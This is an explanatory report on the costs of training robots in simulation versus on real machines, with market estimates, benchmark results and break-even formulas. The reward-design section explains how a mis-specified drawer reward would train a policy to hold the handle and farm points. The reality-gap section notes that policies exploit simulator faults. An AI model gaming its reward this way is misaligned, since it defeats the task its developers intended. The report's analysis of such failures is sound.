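# The economics of physical AI: what simulation saves, and how large the markets for robots and simulated worlds could be

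## What physical AI is and why it is trained in simulation

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a machine such as a robot, a car or a drone. Most factory robots are not physical AI, because they repeat motions that an engineer programmed in advance. A welding arm, for example, joins the same two parts of a car frame thousands of times. According to the Bank of America Institute, physical AI differs because it learns. A system gets better at picking up an object by trying, receiving feedback and trying again. Developers gather much of that experience in simulated three-dimensional environments, since practice on real machines is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. The field's economics depend heavily on how much real-world practice simulation can replace.

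### The basic terms

A warehouse robot might be an arm on a wheeled base that drives to a shelf, takes down a bottle of shampoo and puts it in a customer's crate. Its cameras and joint sensors produce readings many times a second. A trained program, called the *policy*, turns those readings into actions, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper. Many current policies also take a written instruction. The AI developer Anthropic describes these "vision-language-action" models as pretrained policies that map camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions.

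Engineers train such a policy rather than write it line by line. In one method, a person steers the robot remotely (*teleoperation*) and records each successful pick as a *demonstration*. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that somebody does this hundreds of times for a task, and a model then trains on the recordings. The other method is trial and error, called *reinforcement learning*. The policy attempts the pick, and the training software scores whether the bottle reached the crate and adjusts the policy toward whatever scored well. An untrained policy fails nearly every time, so this takes a great many attempts. On a real robot, each failure uses up machine time and a person's time to reset the shelf, and some failures break a gripper.

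A *simulator* is software that computes what the machine would sense and what its actions would cause. The policy sends the commands it would send to real motors, and the simulator calculates where the arm and the bottle end up and returns the images the cameras would have captured. Developers can run many copies at once, reset them instantly and stage collisions that would not be allowed in a real warehouse. In the Stanford University policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) call training in simulation before deployment standard practice, because real-world testing is expensive or dangerous and some events are too rare to record. Training data is also scarce. Language models learned from text already on the web, but the web has no comparable supply of robot logs that pair what a machine sensed with what it did next. Zhang and colleagues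 consider these logs the field's scarcest input.

A *digital twin* is a simulated copy of one particular machine, site or product. A digital twin of a company's warehouse, unlike a generic simulated warehouse, has the building's actual aisle widths and model of robot arm, so the robot could practise there before starting work.

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from data to predict how an environment changes, often in response to actions. For example, given the current camera view and the command "close the gripper", it predicts what happens next. The term is used loosely, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to systems that draw scenes, simulate them or choose actions. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of cost because it refers to one way of building a simulator, with its own price and faults.

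### Three ways to make a simulated environment

The oldest simulation method uses the equations of physics. An engineer gives every object a shape, a mass and a friction value, and the software advances the scene in tiny steps. In the simplest scheme, an object with mass $m$ under a force $F$ gets a new velocity $v' = v + (F/m)\,\Delta t$ and a new position $x' = x + v'\,\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is a small fraction of a second. Free flight is easy to simulate, but contact is hard. When rubber fingers squeeze a half-full shampoo bottle, the software has to calculate where they touch, how far the plastic gives and whether the bottle slips. The method is mature, and companies already model factories and cities on platforms such as Nvidia's Omniverse, but Zhang and colleagues describe building each environment as slow, specialist work.

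Reconstruction builds a simulated scene from photographs of a real place. Someone carries a camera through a warehouse, and software matches the same points across many photographs, works out where each was taken, and recovers a three-dimensional scene that a simulated camera can view from new angles. The result can look very like the building, but it records only surfaces. It does not include the weight of a bottle or show that the bottle and its shelf are separate objects. Engineers therefore tend to use the scan as scenery and add physics to the objects the robot will touch.

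Nobody programs the physics into a learned world model. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) contrasts this with commercial video games, whose engineers wrote millions of lines of code for gravity, collisions and lighting. A generative world model, which produces the next video frame after each action, learns such things as a by-product of training and stores them in its weights. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 also learned its own vocabulary of actions from unlabelled video. Other world models, such as V-JEPA 2, predict compact mathematical summaries of a scene instead of images. After fine-tuning on only 62 hours of robot interaction, V-JEPA 2 could plan tasks with objects and settings absent from its training.

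Making a new environment might take little more than a text prompt, but the result is hard to trust. When Genie 3 was released in 2025, its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes before objects began to shift or vanish. Zhang and colleagues worry more about errors that nobody sees, because every policy trained in a flawed world inherits the flaw. If a simulated bottle sinks a millimetre into the gripper's fingers, the video looks fine, but the policy learns a grip that drops real bottles.

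### From computing to paid work

Developers pay for computing to generate simulated experience, which they use to train and test a policy. They then move the policy to a real machine, usually with some loss of performance, called the *sim-to-real gap*. Revenue comes only when the machine does work that somebody pays for, so a simulated hour is worth only what it adds to the machine's later earnings or saves in real practice and testing. The savings in testing alone can be large. The Toyota Research Institute, for example, compared a pretrained policy with single-task policies over 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones.

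Forecasters use "the market" to mean sales of simulation tools and data, sales of machines, or the wages of the work that machines could do. These amounts can differ greatly. Suppose a country employs 100,000 warehouse pickers at $40,000 a year each, a wage bill of $4 billion a year, and a $50,000 robot can do one picker's work for five years. If every warehouse switched, 100,000 robots would be in use (the *stock*). Owners would replace a fifth of them each year (the *flow*), so robot makers would sell 20,000 machines a year for $1 billion. If the makers spent 3% of that revenue on simulation software, computing and data, the simulation business would take in $30 million a year.

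The market for a single trade can therefore be put at $4 billion, $1 billion or $30 million a year, and the largest figure is more than 130 times the smallest. The $4 billion is the most buyers could save before paying for machines, power, repairs and supervision, not revenue that anyone collects.

Robot sales are small compared with the best-known claims about physical AI. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates annual sales of roughly $10–15 billion for warehouse robotics and about $40 billion for industrial robots, most of them machines with little autonomy. These estimates are uncertain, and the market-research figures behind the warehouse estimate range from $6.5 billion to $15 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has spoken of a "$50 trillion" transformation of manufacturing and logistics, about a thousand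 times the combined sales of both kinds of robot.

### What autonomous robots can do now

The share of any wage bill that robots could replace depends on what they can do unaided. Rivière and Denain judged the best available robot of any shape on each of fourteen tasks for reliability, speed, cost and *transfer*, meaning performance with unfamiliar objects and places. They left out robots that follow scripts or are controlled remotely, and sorted the tasks into five levels of readiness as of February 2026.

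| Level | What it requires | Tasks at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills shown, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task shown in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
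| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking items of varied weight and fragility; underwater inspection |

The shampoo-picking robot belongs to the bottom row. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods at close to human speed and calls a person when it cannot handle an item. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability in such warehouses above 99%, possibly at 99.9%. Vulcan works in a zone that people do not enter, and its owner can arrange the building around it, which helps enormously and is not possible in a family kitchen. Moving about also tolerates larger errors than handling things, and movement skills learned in simulation carry over more reliably. A robot can be ten centimetres off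 when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

Outside such cases, robots typically work at a third to a tenth of human speed. Rivière and Denain do not regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work twenty hours a day. Their argument holds only at the faster end of the range. At a third of human speed, a robot working twenty hours does almost seven hours of human work, close to a full shift. At a tenth, it does only two, so the invented country would need four robots for every picker. Yearly robot sales would in theory quadruple to $4 billion, but that equals the whole wage bill, so warehouses would have no reason to buy the robots.

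Rivière and Denain identify transfer as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations come from robots that developers tuned for one task in one setting. For instance, a robot from the start-up Physical Intelligence opened a lockbox and a door with a key, but it aligned the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Each new site or product therefore adds data and training costs. Narrow skill can still pay where the objects hardly vary. DYNA Robotics' machine, for example, folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Among household tasks, only laundry folding and tidying had good evidence of transfer. One policy folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

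Robots have improved since February. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in November. Apptronik's humanoid robots ran it in a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They took metal brackets from loose bins in the order the line needed and placed them in sorted containers, with 96% success. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that in laboratory tests the success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93%, and for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

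For a factory, the 4% of picks that fail matter most. At an assumed 300 picks an hour, a robot with a 96% success rate fails every five minutes, while one with a 99.9% rate fails about every three hours. Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the cost of sorting each bracket.

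General-purpose language models can now also control robots by writing code. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten household and light industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 dishwasher episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

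That matches Epoch AI's split between moving and handling, though the test was a simulation, and language models have difficulty handling objects when they control a robot directly. Anthropic found that they do far better when they supervise a pretrained robot policy. A dedicated humanoid from the company Figure was already loading larger dishes into a dishwasher by February.

On real robots the language models are still slow and expensive. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that ranks robot policies, reports that the best of them finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing fees. The hypothetical picker earns about $10 in that half hour. But robot control is improving quickly. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks at which the leading policy succeeds in at least 80%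 of attempts rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasted another year, the top system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on the first benchmark, at about $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them. The recent pace is based on less than three months of releases, and two models released eight days apart in November account for much of the rise.

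## What an hour of robot experience costs, real and simulated

Each hour of real robot practice costs a developer wages and wear on machinery, and the thousandth hour costs about as much as the first. With simulation, much of the money goes into building the scene, and each extra hour then costs from a tenth of a cent to more than $50, depending on how the simulator works. Whether simulation saves money depends on the cost of the scene, the cost of each extra hour, and how much a robot learns from a simulated hour.

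### An hour on a real robot

A teleoperation station consists of a robot, a person steering it and the objects for the task. Suppose the operator costs $25 an hour, which is the warehouse picker's wage from the earlier example plus 25% for taxes and benefits. A $50,000 robot that lasts 5,000 working hours costs $10 an hour, repairs add $2 and floor space adds $3. These round-number assumptions put the station at $40 an hour.

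Much of that hour produces no data. After each demonstration somebody has to put the objects back, motors fail and need restarting, and engineers throw out recordings of clumsy or failed attempts. If $W$, $R$ and $S$ are the hourly costs of the operator, the robot and the space, $u$ is the share of paid time spent recording, and $k$ is the share of recordings that engineers keep, then a usable hour costs

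$$c_{\text{real}} = \frac{W + R + S}{u\,k}.$$

With half the shift spent recording and a fifth of the recordings discarded, $c_{\text{real}}$ is $40 / (0.5 × 0.8), or $100. Moving the site to a country where operators cost $5 an hour would lower it to $50. Keeping the $25 operator but recording for 80% of the shift would lower it to $62.50, so a well-organised site can offset much of a wage gap.

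The idle share can be far more than half. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, needed about two working days to collect 200 demonstrations of a robot arm opening a drawer. Each demonstration took nearly five minutes, though the movement itself takes perhaps 20 seconds. If 20 seconds is right, sixteen paid hours produced 67 minutes of recorded motion, and at $40 an hour each recorded hour cost $576. A practised crew in a data factory would work faster than a university lab. But short tasks always cost more per recorded hour, because resetting the scene takes as long after a short movement as after a long one.

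*DexHub and DART* (Park, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) lists the larger collections that roboticists had gathered by teleoperation up to then: 110,000 recordings made with volunteers, 60,000 from a cheap arm, and 76,000 across 564 scenes. At the drawer lab's pace, the 76,000 recordings would take one operator 760 working days and cost about $243,000, not counting the work of moving the robot between scenes. A company that wanted 100,000 usable hours would pay $10 million at $100 an hour and almost $58 million at the drawer lab's rate.

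### Removing the robot, then the operator

One way to cut the cost of robot experience is to keep the human operator and simulate the robot. Park and colleagues built DART, in which the operator wears an augmented-reality headset and steers a simulated robot with hand movements. One click resets the scene. In their user study, nine people with no robotics experience had seven minutes at a time to sort ten nuts and bolts into two boxes. They placed 3.7 parts a minute with real arms and 7.8 with DART. In a larger comparison with 20 participants and four two-handed tasks, DART was again about twice as fast.

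At the prices assumed above, sorting a part costs 18 cents on the real station and about 5 cents in the headset, where the operator is the only expense. The saving comes partly from the display. The headset normally draws the objects itself, so the operator can lean in and look at a bolt from the side without waiting for images to cross the network. When Park and colleagues streamed video of the simulation to the headset instead, speed fell to 3.0–3.6 parts a minute, no better than with the real arms, so the simulation still saved wear on a real robot but no operator time.

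The larger saving comes from copying demonstrations automatically. The software MimicGen cuts a recorded demonstration into segments, such as reaching for a drawer handle, each tied to one object. It then puts the drawer in a new place, shifts the segment to match, stitches the segments together and plays the result in the simulator. If the drawer opens, MimicGen adds the recording to the dataset. Shi and colleagues gave it 20 real demonstrations and got 1,000 successful simulated ones in an hour and a half on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics processor (GPU). Collecting 1,000 by hand at their pace would have taken ten working days.

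The computing costs below assume that renting any GPU costs $3 an hour. Actual prices vary with the chip and the supplier, and the costs scale in proportion. At $3 an hour, the 1,000 simulated demonstrations cost $4.50, or less than half a cent each, compared with $3.20 for each real one. But the simulated demonstrations are variations on the same twenty movements, so a policy learns less from each of them than from a new demonstration.

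### An hour of simulated physics

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations at all, only a great many attempts, and here simulated time is cheapest. The calculation is short. If a GPU gets through $s$ steps a second and each step covers $\Delta t$ seconds of simulated time, it produces $s\,\Delta t$ simulated seconds every second, and therefore

$$\text{simulated hours per GPU-hour} = s\,\Delta t.$$

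A step here means one decision by the policy. The simulator usually divides it into several smaller physics steps and counts them as one.

*Isaac Lab* (2025) describes Nvidia's open-source framework for training robots in simulation. On a server with eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, the software passed 900,000 steps a second while training a robot arm and hand to grasp and lift an object, and 1.6 million while training an arm to open a cabinet drawer. Those speeds include the time spent updating the policy. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, so each GPU ran about 112,500 steps a second for lifting and 200,000 for drawer-opening. If each step simulates 0.02 seconds, a typical interval between robot commands, one GPU-hour yields 2,250 simulated hours of lifting or 4,000 of drawer-opening. At $3 per GPU-hour, a simulated hour costs 0.13 cents for lifting and 0.08 cents for drawer-opening.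 The $100 that buys one usable hour on a real robot buys 75,000 hours of simulated lifting.

Expensive servers are not essential either. Parts of the software still run one calculation at a time on the ordinary processor, and a desktop with a fast processor and one GeForce 5090 gaming card came close to a two-GPU server on the drawer task.

The simulator gave those policies the exact position of every object, which a real robot doesn't have. A robot that works from cameras needs images, and drawing images takes longer than calculating the physics. An RTX Pro 6000 ran out of memory with more than 48 of Nvidia's highest-quality simulated cameras. A faster method draws many robots' views as tiles in one large image, which lets the same GPU handle several thousand cameras. The images are small, 64 pixels square in the grasping test with cameras. If cameras slowed training twentyfold, a simulated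 hour of lifting would still cost less than three cents.

Developers can also avoid rendering most of the images by first training a "teacher" policy on exact positions, without cameras. A "student" policy that receives only images then learns to imitate the teacher, which takes far fewer attempts than learning from scratch. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) leave photorealistic images out of *mjlab*, a lighter framework that runs thousands of simulated robots on one GPU, and point users to this method.

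Training costs add up even at a low hourly price, because trial and error takes so many hours. One recipe in *Isaac Lab* trains a robot arm and hand to turn an object to a chosen orientation. It runs eight training processes side by side for about 16 hours, with one or two GPUs each, and regularly replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best. That is 128 to 256 GPU-hours, or $384 to $768 per attempt, and a developer who changes the task has to pay for another run.

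Simulated experience costs far more when the policy is large. Shi and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model, π0.5, to copy demonstrations, then improved it by trial and error in simulation. For the drawer task, the trial and error took 9.43 hours on two H100s, data-centre GPUs. Including the copying, training took about 20 GPU-hours for roughly 160,000 recorded steps. If each step covered a tenth of a second, that is 4.4 simulated hours at about $14 each, some ten thousand times the price of the lifting example. Almost all of the difference probably comes from running and updating the large policy. Smaller policies or cheaper chips would lower this cost, but better physics software will do little.

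### An hour of generated video

A learned world model starts from a picture and a description instead of a hand-built scene. The best-known family is Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA (2026) launched in June, claiming it would cut training and evaluation cycles "from months to days" but giving no cost comparison. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), the company trained the smaller version, Nano, on 2,048 GB200 GPUs, which would cost over $6,000 an hour at the assumed rent. Nvidia gives the model away, so users pay only to run it.

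Nvidia's *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (November 2026) gives speeds for a robot version. The model generates video at 640 by 352 pixels from a robot's commands. One GB300, a current data-centre GPU, produced 48.1 frames a second. At a playback speed of 30 frames a second, that is 1.6 simulated hours per GPU-hour, or $1.87 per simulated hour. The physics simulator in the lifting example produced about 1,400 times as much simulated time per GPU-hour.

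The gap has several causes. The state of a robot arm and a drawer is a few dozen numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and a physics engine updates them with modest arithmetic. A single frame at 640 by 352 pixels contains about 676,000 colour values, and the model must produce them all with a network of billions of parameters. It does so by *denoising*, which means starting from random noise and running the whole network repeatedly to remove a little of the noise each time. High-quality video takes 30 to 50 passes, according to *Sol Video Inference Engine* (Nvidia's SANA team, 2026). The network also compares every patch of the video with every other patch, so doubling the number of patches roughly quadruples the work of comparing them.

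Nvidia sped up its robot version by training a "student" model to do in 4 denoising passes what the original did in 35. The first student was noticeably worse. Its pixel-by-pixel agreement with the real recordings on 30 test clips was 11.8 decibels, compared with 13.5 for the original. It recovered to 13.5 after further training in which it had to continue from its own imperfect frames. The model now takes 167 milliseconds to generate eight frames, of which about 89 go on denoising and 69 on updating its record of earlier frames. Faster denoising could therefore at most about double its speed.

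That record is also short. In the timed version, it covers 64 groups of four frames, or about 8.5 seconds of video. A physics engine stores the position of a bottle behind a box for as long as the simulation runs, with no extra computation, whereas a video model has to infer it from frames that may no longer be in the record. Nvidia tested the model by replaying recorded or prepared commands and comparing the resulting video with what should have appeared. It did not test whether the model gets contact forces right, or whether a policy could learn a task inside it.

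Higher-resolution video costs more. In *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which covers software for running such models, Cosmos 3 Nano took 28.9 seconds on two H100s to generate 189 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels. Assuming 24 frames a second, that is 7.9 seconds of video, or $22 per simulated hour. In tests by Nvidia's SANA team, the larger Cosmos 3 Super took 353.5 seconds to generate one clip on a single B200 GPU. If that clip was also 7.9 seconds long, a simulated hour would cost $135, more than an hour on the real robot.

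The team cut that to 143.8 seconds, or about $55 an hour. Its method is relevant to costs generally because AI agents did most of the engineering. Separate agents looked for ways to skip passes that changed little, or to use less precise arithmetic in the middle of the process. Another agent combined the results, and a person checked that the video still looked right. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is listed as an author.

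The computing costs so far, at $3 per GPU-hour, compare as follows.

| Source of experience | Simulated hours per GPU-hour | Cost per simulated hour |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, arm opening a drawer, no cameras | 4,000 | $0.0008 |
| Physics, hand lifting an object, no cameras | 2,250 | $0.0013 |
| Copied demonstrations of drawer opening | 3.7 | $0.81 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, robot version, 640 × 352 | 1.6 | $1.87 |
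| Trial and error with a large policy, copying included | 0.2 | $14 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, 1280 × 720 | 0.14 | $22 |
| Cosmos 3 Super, accelerated | 0.05 | $55 |

The Cosmos rows cover only video generation. Training a large policy on that video would take additional computing, as in the row for trial and error.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of simulator. Another model in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* adds realistic surfaces and lighting to depth maps or outlines from a physics simulator. The physics engine tracks where things are, and the video model handles only appearance. This fixes the problem of the short record, but the images still cost as much as other generated video.

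### The cost of building the scene

A physics engine has to be set up before it can produce any simulated hours. Shi and colleagues spent about one working day setting up their simulator, which then served four tabletop tasks. They placed the virtual robot, table and camera to match the real ones, adjusting the camera by hand until the two views roughly agreed. To match the arm's movements, they steered the real arm through one recorded motion, replayed the same commands in the simulator and tuned the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints. The real and simulated grippers then stayed within about two centimetres of each other. A day was enough because the objects were rigid. The half-full shampoo bottle from the warehouse would need a more elaborate model.

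Reinforcement learning also needs a *reward*, a formula that scores each moment of an attempt. For opening a drawer, theirs was in essence

$$r = \bigl(1 - \tanh(5d)\bigr) + 2q,$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres from the gripper to the handle and $q$ is the fraction by which the drawer is open. A gripper 20 centimetres away scores 0.24 and one at the handle scores 1. Pulling the drawer adds up to 2 more, and a reward of 5 follows once it is about 90% open. The middle terms are there because an untrained robot almost never opens a drawer by accident, and a reward for success alone would give it nothing to learn from.

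Small mistakes in such a formula can ruin a training run. If the attempt ended as soon as the drawer was open, a robot that held the handle for 100 steps would collect 100 points, while one that opened the drawer at once would collect about 5. Training would then produce a robot that holds the handle without opening the drawer. Finding and fixing problems like this takes skilled labor, which is part of the fixed cost, along with the furniture.

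Reconstructing scenes from video has made them much cheaper to build. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) turns one ordinary video of a tabletop into a working simulation. The software picks out objects one at a time, removing each from the image and filling in what was behind it. It then generates a three-dimensional model of each object, puts the models in place, and runs the physics engine until nothing overlaps. This takes about five minutes per object. Three more minutes of a person's time per object improved the match to the real shapes from 0.81–0.92 to 0.93–0.99, where 1 is perfect. A realistic background can add 90 minutes of computing on an older gaming GPU.

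A scene with ten objects therefore takes 50 minutes of computing and half an hour of a person's time. If we also assume that the person is an engineer who costs $80 an hour, the scene costs about $43, or $47 with the background. The day of manual work by Shi and colleagues would cost $640 at the same rate, though it also covered the robot's controls. The same software can then produce variations that would each have taken an artist some time, such as a mug with a different handle or a spoon on the other side of the plate.

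Photographs don't show weight or friction, so Ranawaka and colleagues use a general-purpose AI model to estimate them from the images. For drawers and doors, the model writes a short program describing the hinge or slide, the simulator moves the part, and a second model reviews a video of the movement and flags errors to correct. The method handles only tabletop scenes so far. The estimates will often be good enough, but where they are wrong, an hour of experience in a cheap scene can be less useful than an hour in an expensive one.

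Coding agents are taking over the programming that remains. Zakka and colleagues designed mjlab so that agents can check their own edits and run its tests, and they report that agents wrote several recent contributions from start to finish. Those tests catch code that crashes or breaks an existing feature. They don't catch a reward function that mistakenly rewards a robot for holding a handle, because that code runs without errors. An agent could find the mistake by training a policy and watching what it does, and repeated attempts are cheap because physics simulation costs a fraction of a cent per simulated hour.

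### When simulation pays for itself

Let $F$ be the fixed cost of scenes, objects and rewards, $c_{\text{sim}}$ the cost of a simulated hour and $w$ the number of real hours that one simulated hour can replace. A value of $w = 0.1$ means that ten simulated hours teach as much as one real one. Buying $N$ simulated hours costs $F + c_{\text{sim}}N$, and they replace real practice that would have cost $w\,c_{\text{real}}N$. The two amounts are equal at

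$$N^{*} = \frac{F}{w\,c_{\text{real}} - c_{\text{sim}}}.$$

Beyond $N^{*}$ hours, simulation saves money. If $w\,c_{\text{real}}$ is no greater than $c_{\text{sim}}$, simulation never breaks even, because each additional simulated hour costs at least as much as the real practice it replaces.

The drawer task is a worked example with measured times and assumed prices. The setup cost $F$ is $640, for one engineer's day. A recorded real hour cost $576 and a simulated hour $14, counting all of the policy's training in simulation. The policy trained in simulation and on 20 real demonstrations beat one trained on 200 real demonstrations alone. Simulation therefore replaced at least 180 real demonstrations, or one hour of recorded motion at 20 seconds each. This took 4.4 simulated hours, so $w$ is at least 0.23.

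The formula then gives a break-even point of about 5.5 simulated hours. Shi and colleagues used 4.4, so for the drawer task alone, simulation cost $701 and saved only $576 in real data collection. But the same setup served four tasks. If a quarter of the setup cost is charged to the drawer, $F$ is $160, the break-even point is 1.4 hours, and simulation saves $355. It also saved time, because the eleven hours of computing could run overnight, when the operator wasn't working.

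The result is sensitive to $w$. The table shows how many simulated hours it takes to break even, still assuming a $640 setup and $14 per simulated hour, when a real hour costs what it did in the drawer lab and when it costs $100, as at a better-run site.

| Real hours replaced by one simulated hour ($w$) | Break-even if a real hour costs $576 | Break-even if a real hour costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
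| 1 | 1.1 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 0.5 | 2.3 hours | 18 hours |
| 0.2 | 6.3 hours | 107 hours |
| 0.1 | 15 hours | never |
| 0.05 | 43 hours | never |
| 0.02 | never | never |

Simulation is easiest to justify where real data collection is badly organised or unusually slow. A company that already runs an efficient teleoperation site benefits less. For such a company, simulation with a large policy saves money only if each simulated hour replaces at least 0.14 of a real hour.

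Cheaper scenes do not change that limit, which moves only with a lower $c_{\text{sim}}$ or a higher $w$. Bringing $F$ down from $640 to $64 divides every number in the table by ten, which matters a good deal for a firm that needs a new scene for every customer, but it leaves the "never" entries unchanged. For a small policy that learns without cameras, $c_{\text{sim}}$ is so low that a simulated hour is worth running even if it replaces only one 75,000th of a real hour. Generated video needs a much higher $w$. If a real hour costs $100, and before counting the policy's own training, $w$ must exceed 0.02 for the fast robot version of Cosmos 3 Nano, 0.22 for the sharper one and 0.55 for Cosmos 3 Super. But the fixed cost of video is small, because a new scene can start from a photograph, so video is more attractive for a few hours in each of many places than for thousands of hours in one.

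The value of $w$ also falls as the hours accumulate. The first hundred copies of a demonstration give the policy practice with a drawer in new positions, but the ten-thousandth adds very little. $w$ can even be zero from the start, in which case free simulation would not save any real practice. On a pick-and-place task that π0.5 already did fairly well, adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations to 50 real ones moved the success rate from 71.9% to 68.8%, a difference well within the noise of the test.

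## How well simulated performance predicts physical performance

How many real hours a simulated hour can replace depends on how closely results in the simulator match results on the real machine, and the match is never exact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), distinguishes errors in the simulated environment from the loss of performance they cause. A large error can be harmless if, for example, the simulated friction is wrong but the policy grips firmly enough for any likely friction. Even a small error can make a policy fail on the real machine, because trial and error favours whatever scores well, including tricks that exploit a fault in the simulator and that no real gripper could perform.

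### Where the gap comes from

Contact causes much of the trouble when robots handle things. Real materials give under pressure, and friction changes as surfaces slide. To run fast, simulators usually replace all this with a few contact points and springs. Suppose two fingers hold a 400-gram bottle of shampoo, which weighs 3.9 newtons. The grip holds if

$$2\mu F \ge mg,$$

where $F$ is the force of each finger, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $mg$ the weight. If an engineer sets $\mu$ to 0.5, a squeeze of 4.5 newtons is enough, and the policy drops nothing in simulation. If the real bottle is damp and its $\mu$ is 0.35, the same squeeze supports only 3.2 newtons, and the robot drops every bottle. A moderate error in one number has taken the success rate from 100% to zero.

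Soft objects are harder still, because most robot simulators treat everything as perfectly rigid. A towel or a cable changes shape whenever the robot moves it, and a policy trained on rigid shapes can behave unpredictably when the object folds. Robot arms also bend and vibrate under load, which these simulators also leave out.

A simulated motor typically delivers the commanded force at once, while a real one lags, has slack in its gears and is affected by hidden filters in the manufacturer's firmware. On a mobile robot, every joint also weakens as the battery drains. If a gripper moves at half a metre a second and the simulator leaves out a 40-millisecond delay, the real gripper will be two centimetres from its simulated position. At a fifth of that speed, the error is four millimetres. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore list slower movement among the remedies, but the buyer then gets a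 slower robot.

Simulated camera images often lack lens flare, distortion from fast movement and the odd reflections of real surfaces. Depth images, which record distance instead of colour, transfer better, so many developers use them. But simulators tend to add the same random noise everywhere, while real depth cameras lose data mainly at the edges of objects.

People are the least predictable part of a robot's surroundings. Simulated people usually follow preset paths and react in a few simple ways, so a policy could learn to expect people to always step aside. The paired experiments described below all test how robots handle objects, not how they behave around people.

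### Why walking transfers better than handling

Four-legged robots trained in simulation cross rough ground, and drones trained the same way have beaten human champions in races. A walking simulation mostly has to model the robot itself, and the maker has weighed and measured every part. The robot's feet touch only a few spots on ground that doesn't move. A foot that pushes sideways with a fifth of the weight it carries slips only when $\mu$ falls below 0.2, so the error in $\mu$ that caused every bottle to be dropped doesn't make it slip. The robot can also correct a slightly bad step with the next one. Walking policies can rely largely on joint and balance sensors, which avoids the camera problem.

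A policy for handling objects needs a simulator that is roughly right about everything the robot picks up, whereas a policy for walking needs one that is roughly right about only the robot. Each new object has its own shape, weight and friction. The fingers touch it in several places at once, often out of the camera's view, and dropping it ends the attempt. Some handling skills do transfer from simulation, and Aljalbout and colleagues give rearranging objects on a table and assembly as examples.

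A walking robot can transfer well from simulation and still be unsafe, because success rates for walking count falls but not the injuries they cause. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose MIT group began building humanoids in 1992 and whose current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, advises people to stay three metres from a full-size walking humanoid. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), he explains that these robots use strong motors to pump in energy to keep their balance, and that in a fall this energy goes into flailing metal legs. A humanoid with the same proportions as today's small ones but twice the height has eight times the mass.

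### Measuring the gap

Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated one. The plainest measure is the difference,

$$g_i = S_i - R_i .$$

Developers often care more about which of several policies is best, so they also compute the correlation of the scores across policies:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}},$$

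where the bars denote averages. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, wherever that line runs. A variant, Spearman's correlation, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks.

Neither correlation shows what a wrong ranking costs. *Mean maximum rank violation* does. For each pair of policies, let $V_{ij} = |R_i - R_j|$ if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for $N$ policies,

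$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j V_{ij}.$$

Confusing two policies does no harm if they are equally good, but a lot if one is good and the other is bad. The table compares two hypothetical simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Policy B | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Policy C | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| Policy D | 30% | 10% | 35% |
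| Average difference | | −20 points | 0 points |
| Correlation $r$ | | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |

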